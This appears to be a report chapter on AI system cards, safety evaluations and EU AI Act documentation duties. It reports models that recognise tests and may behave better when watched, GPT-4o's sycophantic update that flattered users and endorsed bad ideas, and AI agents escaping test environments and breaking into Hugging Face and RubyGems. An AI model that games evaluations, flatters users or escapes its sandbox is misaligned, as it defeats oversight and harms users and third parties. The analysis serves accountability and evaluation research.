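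Staff impressions can also conflict with the remaining tests. In the CoBench test, a model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's past code, logs and messages, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have investigated more briefly for the same computing budget. Both models scored well below the 85% that Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its researchers, so the disagreement did not affect the rating. If the scores had been closer to 85%, Anthropic would have had to decide whether to rely on the test or on its staff's judgment.

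### When a model recognises a test

A safety test is useful only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Language models can often detect that a scenario is artificial, and may behave better because of it. A developer can estimate how often a model recognises a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this can miss cases where the model doesn't mention it.

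Critics of the Mythos 5.2 card objected in November 2026 that it measures how often the model recognises tests but not how recognition changes its behaviour. The difference matters for interpreting the other results. Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises, and let its rate of bad behaviour be a in recognised tests and b in the rest. Then:

observed rate of bad behaviour = r × a + (1 − r) × b

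Suppose two models each recognise 90% of tests and misbehave in 0.59% of them overall. The first misbehaves at the same rate whether or not it recognises a test. The second misbehaves in 0.1% of the tests it recognises and 5% of the others (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%). A system card that reports only the 90% and the 0.59% would make the models look identical. If users' real requests resemble the unrecognised tests, the second model will misbehave more than eight times as often as the first.

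To measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, evaluators can run the same test twice, once normally and once while suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Comparing tests the model recognised with tests it did not is not enough, because the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, the most contrived scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise and the most likely to elicit misbehaviour.

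Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 while suppressing internal activity linked to their awareness of being tested. Behaviour became slightly worse in Mythos Preview, and deception rose more in Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. The method is imperfect because suppressing this activity may affect more than a model's awareness of the test, but it gives readers an estimate of how much that awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic had already published such estimates, which makes the criticism of the Mythos 5.2 card more persuasive.

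In the August report, Anthropic argues that a model's ability to recognize tests only partly undermines the company's alignment tests. Mowshowitz replies that this ability would undermine them much more if the model were dangerous, because a dangerous model would have more reason to behave well when watched. A result that is reassuring about an ordinary model may therefore be almost useless as evidence about the rare dangerous model the test is meant to catch.

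### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and explained its decision to release it only afterwards. The update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive behaviour. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

The company published a short explanation the next day, blaming too much attention to short-term feedback from users. A longer one followed on May 2, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*. It describes the evidence available before the release:

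| Evidence | Result | Effect on the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | Generally good | Supported release |
| Trial with a small group of users | They seemed to like the new version | Supported release |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Overruled |
| A test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process | None |

OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its pre-release checks did not yet include this work. The company later judged that releasing the update was a mistake.

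OpenAI also offered a technical explanation. Training scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to earn higher scores. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the influence of the main score that had kept flattery in check. In an invented example, a candid answer gets 0.8 from the main score and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main score alone favours the candid answer. If user ratings count for 30% of the total, the candid answer gets 0.68 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) and the flattering one gets 0.69. Each change may look harmless when tested separately, but adding a score with a modest weight can reverse which answer training favours.

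After the incident, OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when other results are good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- add tests for sycophancy
- let some users try new versions early
- announce even subtle updates.

It admitted that it had not announced this update prominently and that its release notes had contained too little information.

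In its May account, OpenAI was unusually frank and included the testers' concerns, which it had left out in April. But it did not quote what the testers wrote, name who overruled them, or disclose how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had mild doubts about every release, ignoring them would have been more understandable. A decision record from April 24 could have preserved the objection, the reason for overruling it, and a result that would lead OpenAI to reverse the update.

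### Comparing one developer's cards with another's

Campsie and colleagues identify several reasons why system cards are hard to compare. Some cards concentrate on capabilities and others on safety. Developers often choose different tests, and even when they use the same test, they may give the model different tools, questions or amounts of time to reason. On older benchmarks, the leading models' scores are so close to the maximum that small differences mean little. Some claims have no common measure, such as OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its "most aligned model".

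The 22 cards also vary greatly in length. They average about 21,600 words, but those that Campsie and colleagues count as system cards average 30,700, so the rest must be much shorter. xAI's Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind.

Free Systems' *Model Cards* website presents information from the system cards of 28 models from nine developers as trading cards, to make comparison easier. Its entry for GPT-6 Astra lists a capability score of 99 and the finding that the model leaves much work unfinished in tests of business processes. The site is a good way to choose which documents to read next, but it can't solve the underlying problem that the models were tested under different conditions.

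The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers found developers especially secretive about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

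The 2025 edition used revised indicators and added several developers, so the fall does not prove that the same companies disclosed less about the same things. The index also counts topics rather than pages, so a company can publish 49 pages on alignment and still lose points for a single vague paragraph on training data. The index is therefore useful for finding omissions but is a poor measure of the quality of the published tests.

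### Separate test records and updated cards

One proposed remedy is to document each test separately from the models it evaluates. Eval Factsheets, a questionnaire published by Bordes and colleagues in December 2025, covers who made a test, what it measures, what material it uses, how it produces a score and what evidence shows that the score is reliable. Developers could then cite a numbered version of the test in their system cards. If a new version of a virology test changed the ranking of two models, a reader could look up how the test had changed.

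Test records could also prevent some simple errors. In its June corrections to the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic admitted that it had described a change to one benchmark's grading that it had not yet applied to the published scores. Software that copied the settings from each test run would avoid this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 contained a more serious mistake about ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles. The company first reported that it had trained the model only on the public training puzzles, when it had also used the public test puzzles. It corrected the text and replaced the scores with results on puzzles it had not used in training.

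Two companies can both publish factsheets and still choose different tests. Developers also have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since a model trained on the answers would score well without having the ability being tested. They could still help readers interpret a score by publishing the number of questions, the tools allowed, the grading method and the date of each change to the test.

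The other remedy is to keep updating a card after release. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues proposed a related idea, "reward reports", which are regularly updated documents that record what a system is trained to optimise and how this changes over time. A reward report for GPT-4o would have included the new score based on users' ratings and the effect OpenAI expected that score to have. Most readers would have ignored the entry, but researchers investigating the model's flattery would have known to examine that score.

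Frequent updates take work, and they can make it harder to find out what a company believed on the day of a release. Anthropic's changelogs address the second problem by dating each correction and describing the old text. This matters even for small edits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 first described a commitment as applying to "all future models" above a certain level of capability. Four days after the first listed corrections, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", to match the wording of the original commitment. Without the changelog, a reader would not know that the card had briefly described a broader commitment.

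Dated corrections fix mistakes in a card, but a statement can also become outdated. Anyone who saved the Mythos 5 card in July has a document that rates the risk from misalignment as "very low", a rating Anthropic has since replaced. A permanent web page for each model could keep the original card unchanged and, above it, list later incidents, new ratings and changes to the model.

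## Documentation duties in the EU AI Act

AI companies mostly decide for themselves what goes into a system card. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets out what certain developers must write down, how long they must keep it and who can demand to see it. Its most detailed documentation rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, assessing credit and deciding on welfare benefits. These rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, but separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT and Claude, already apply.

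The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must write

A provider must write technical documentation for a high-risk system before selling it, and must keep the documentation up to date. Annex IV of the Act lists the minimum contents, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* web page reproduces the annex in full.

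Suppose a small company sells a program that scores job applications from 0 to 1. A supermarket chain uses it to choose store managers and automatically rejects everyone who scores below 0.60. The provider's documentation might include these invented entries:

| Annex IV requirement | Possible entry |
| --- | --- |
| Intended purpose and version | Shortlisting applicants for management jobs in shops; version 3.2 |
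| Key design choices, with rationale and assumptions | The program counts gaps in employment, because recruiters believe that people with gaps leave sooner |
| What the system optimises | Agreement with recruiters' past decisions |
| Trade-offs | Ignoring gaps would treat men and women more equally but lower accuracy from 81% to 79% |
| Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of data | 40,000 applications to six retailers from 2019 to 2025, with recruiters' decisions as labels; incomplete forms removed |
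| Accuracy, overall and for particular groups | The program passes 80% of suitable applicants without a career break and 62% of those with one |
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes | It may reject people who stopped work to care for relatives, most of whom are women |
| Tests | Logs, and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed |

A regulator could learn from this that the provider knew the program rejected suitable applicants with a career break almost twice as often as other suitable applicants (38% against 20%), and that it accepted the difference to gain two percentage points of accuracy.

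Annex IV covers only the trade-offs a provider makes in meeting the Act's own technical requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight, so a choice made to save money could go unrecorded. It requires signatures only on test reports, and it doesn't mention confidence intervals, calibration or thresholds. The supermarket in the example chose the cutoff of 0.60, and the Act does not clearly require it to record why. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before using it, but ordinary private employers don't have to.

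Providers of recruitment software check their own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to read the documentation before the software goes on sale. Of the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor.

### Logs, instructions and explanations

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the Act specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A recruitment program's log might therefore contain each applicant's score but not the facts that lowered it.

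Under Article 13, the provider must give deployers instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight. The instructions must also describe the system's performance for particular groups "when appropriate", and its ability to explain its outputs "where applicable". These qualifications are open to interpretation. For example, a provider could claim that results for people with career breaks were not appropriate to include, although a supermarket would need them to judge whether automatic rejection was fair.

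Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The minimum for logs is six months. Six months may be enough for one applicant's complaint, since in Germany, for example, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination. But a regulator may need several years of decisions to find a pattern, and most of the logs from those years could be gone even though the design documents are still available.

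Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the supermarket example, a useful answer would be that the program scored the application at 0.57, below the cutoff, mainly because of a three-year gap in employment. The supermarket can give this answer only if the program shows which facts affected the score.

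Applicants may already have a similar right under data protection law if software alone made the decision. In a 2025 case about an automated credit check in Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, but that describing how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a court or regulator, which decides how much the applicant may see.

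### Which document answers which question

| Who asks | Question | Best document | Who may see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected applicant | Did software reject me, and why? | The employer's explanation | The applicant |
| Supermarket | How often does the program reject suitable people? | Instructions for use | The supermarket, and the public through an EU database |
| Regulator | Why does the program count career breaks, and did the provider know the effect? | Technical documentation | Regulators; equality bodies through them |
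| Regulator | What happened to this application? | Logs | The supermarket or provider, whichever holds them, and regulators |

The applicant has no general right to the technical documentation, which is the best evidence that the provider knew about the problem. She could complain to the regulator and hope that it investigates. An equality body could also request the documentation from the regulator if its work required it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus, clarified this route.

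A company can argue that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the Act's list, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The omnibus also removed the requirement to include a summary of the company's grounds in the public database. The company must still register the system and keep its full assessment, which regulators can request, but a journalist would have less information for identifying companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

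Another change helps companies that build on other people's software. If a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and supply enough documentation to assess compliance. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use could be enough. However, suppliers whose models or tools go into a high-risk system generally need a written agreement to share information.

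### When the rules apply

The omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. It changed the timetable as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listed uses, such as recruitment, education, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems covered by product-safety laws, such as those for medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
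| Existing systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 | August 2, 2030 |

Machinery now has a separate route, under which the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery law by August 2, 2028.

The delay may be longer in practice. A private company's system that is already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the omnibus, this exemption covers further copies of the same type and model. The recruitment company could launch its program in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. Software companies update their products often, so many may lose the exemption fairly soon, but the exemption gives them a reason to describe their updates as minor.

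The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter, and the omnibus did not postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A rejected applicant therefore probably could not use Article 86 before then.

### General-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties since August 2, 2025. They must:

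- keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and national authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as loss of control and help with cyberattacks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of open-source models below that level are exempt from the first two duties in the list. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

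A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. It includes the Model Documentation Form, which covers a model's architecture, licence, uses, training data, computing power and energy consumption. The form also has a "decision rationale" field, where developers explain how and why they made the main choices in training. System cards often leave out this explanation. Companies that sign the code agree to keep each version of the form for ten years after the model's release.

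The form marks who may receive each item. For example, companies building on the model can learn the type and origin of its data, but only regulators can request the reasons for training choices. The code encourages model developers to consider publishing the information but does not require it. Users of GPT or Claude must therefore usually rely on the system card.

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Detailed rules for the tests and for proceedings that could lead to a fine took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

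### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped their test environments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's case concerns the three Claude intrusions described in the previous section.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews article cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*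 (Stanciuc, 2026). As of December 6, no formal investigation had opened.

The companies may have a defence because the Act excludes some research. One exclusion covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Another covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the Act because they happened during tests.

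*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Commission's position that the duty to manage systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On this view, a company could break the law by assessing risk poorly during internal research, even if the model never went on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. The Act regulates products and depends heavily on when a company puts one on the market, which makes it hard to apply to an accident in a laboratory.

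The exception for real-world testing doesn't settle the question. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes by accident, even into real systems like Hugging Face's, is not obviously part of such a trial.

The companies' argument is weakest for models already on the market, because the exclusion for testing covers only work done before a model goes on the market. It is stronger for models that were never released. That matters for OpenAI, whose technical report found that an internal research model had "the broadest confirmed role" in the Hugging Face incident, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Andrš argues that companies can't assume models they keep in-house fall outside the Act. One of the Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, partly supports this.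 It excuses models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a research model to build its next commercial product might not qualify.

### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, both require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days for a report, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, while New York allows 72 hours. Under the EU code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, so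 it addresses unreleased models more directly than the EU Act does. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, so a developer might not have to report an agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone. Both states can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation.

### Cost, box-ticking and confidentiality

The main argument for compulsory records is that companies have little reason to volunteer the most damaging ones. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic support this, since what the two companies had handed over voluntarily did not satisfy the regulator. A legal duty also gives a regulator a definite requirement to enforce, and it applies to companies that would never publish a system card.

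Companies object to the cost. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that complying with the high-risk requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4%, plus up to €7,500 for checking compliance. According to the omnibus, the burden has been heavier than expected because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. This is a good reason to finish the standards, but weak evidence that writing down design choices is itself too expensive. Small and medium-sized companies will be able to use a simplified form, which must still cover every element of Annex IV. If the form leaves only a line for the reasons behind a design, companies may shorten those first, even though they are the most useful part of the file.

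A more serious objection is that providers may treat documentation as box-ticking. Most of the 25 statements that Brandes examined in another compulsory EU database did not explain why the rule applied. A provider could write that it chose a design "to ensure high performance" and claim to have given its rationale. Regulators can prevent this only if they read the files and reject poor ones. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its new powers took effect. The office has since sent requests to more than 30 providers. That is roughly one safety specialist per provider, and the office has yet to take on its new responsibility for some AI systems under the omnibus.

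Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access to documents is not enough, because companies don't have to disclose their judgements about safety as decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test or when to stop testing. This is slightly overstated, since the Act does require the reasons for the main choices in a model's design and training. The argument is more convincing about testing, because a company can report every result without explaining why it ran no further tests. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without requiring companies to make any particular choice.

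Early compliance has been uneven. Soares reports that some providers had not published the required summaries of their training data more than a year after the duty took effect. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. These cases show that providers don't always produce the records the law requires, but they also gave the Commission specific failures to pursue. There is no comparable evidence for high-risk systems because their rules have not taken effect.

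Companies also worry that documentation will expose trade secrets or help attackers, so the Act requires regulators to keep what they receive confidential. That makes it safer for companies to be frank, but leaves fewer readers who might notice a mistake. The US hospital rule instead gave information to users, though the government found no evidence that they read it. Under the Act, outsiders can't tell whether a company's Model Documentation Form is thorough or nearly empty unless the company publishes it or the Commission takes action.
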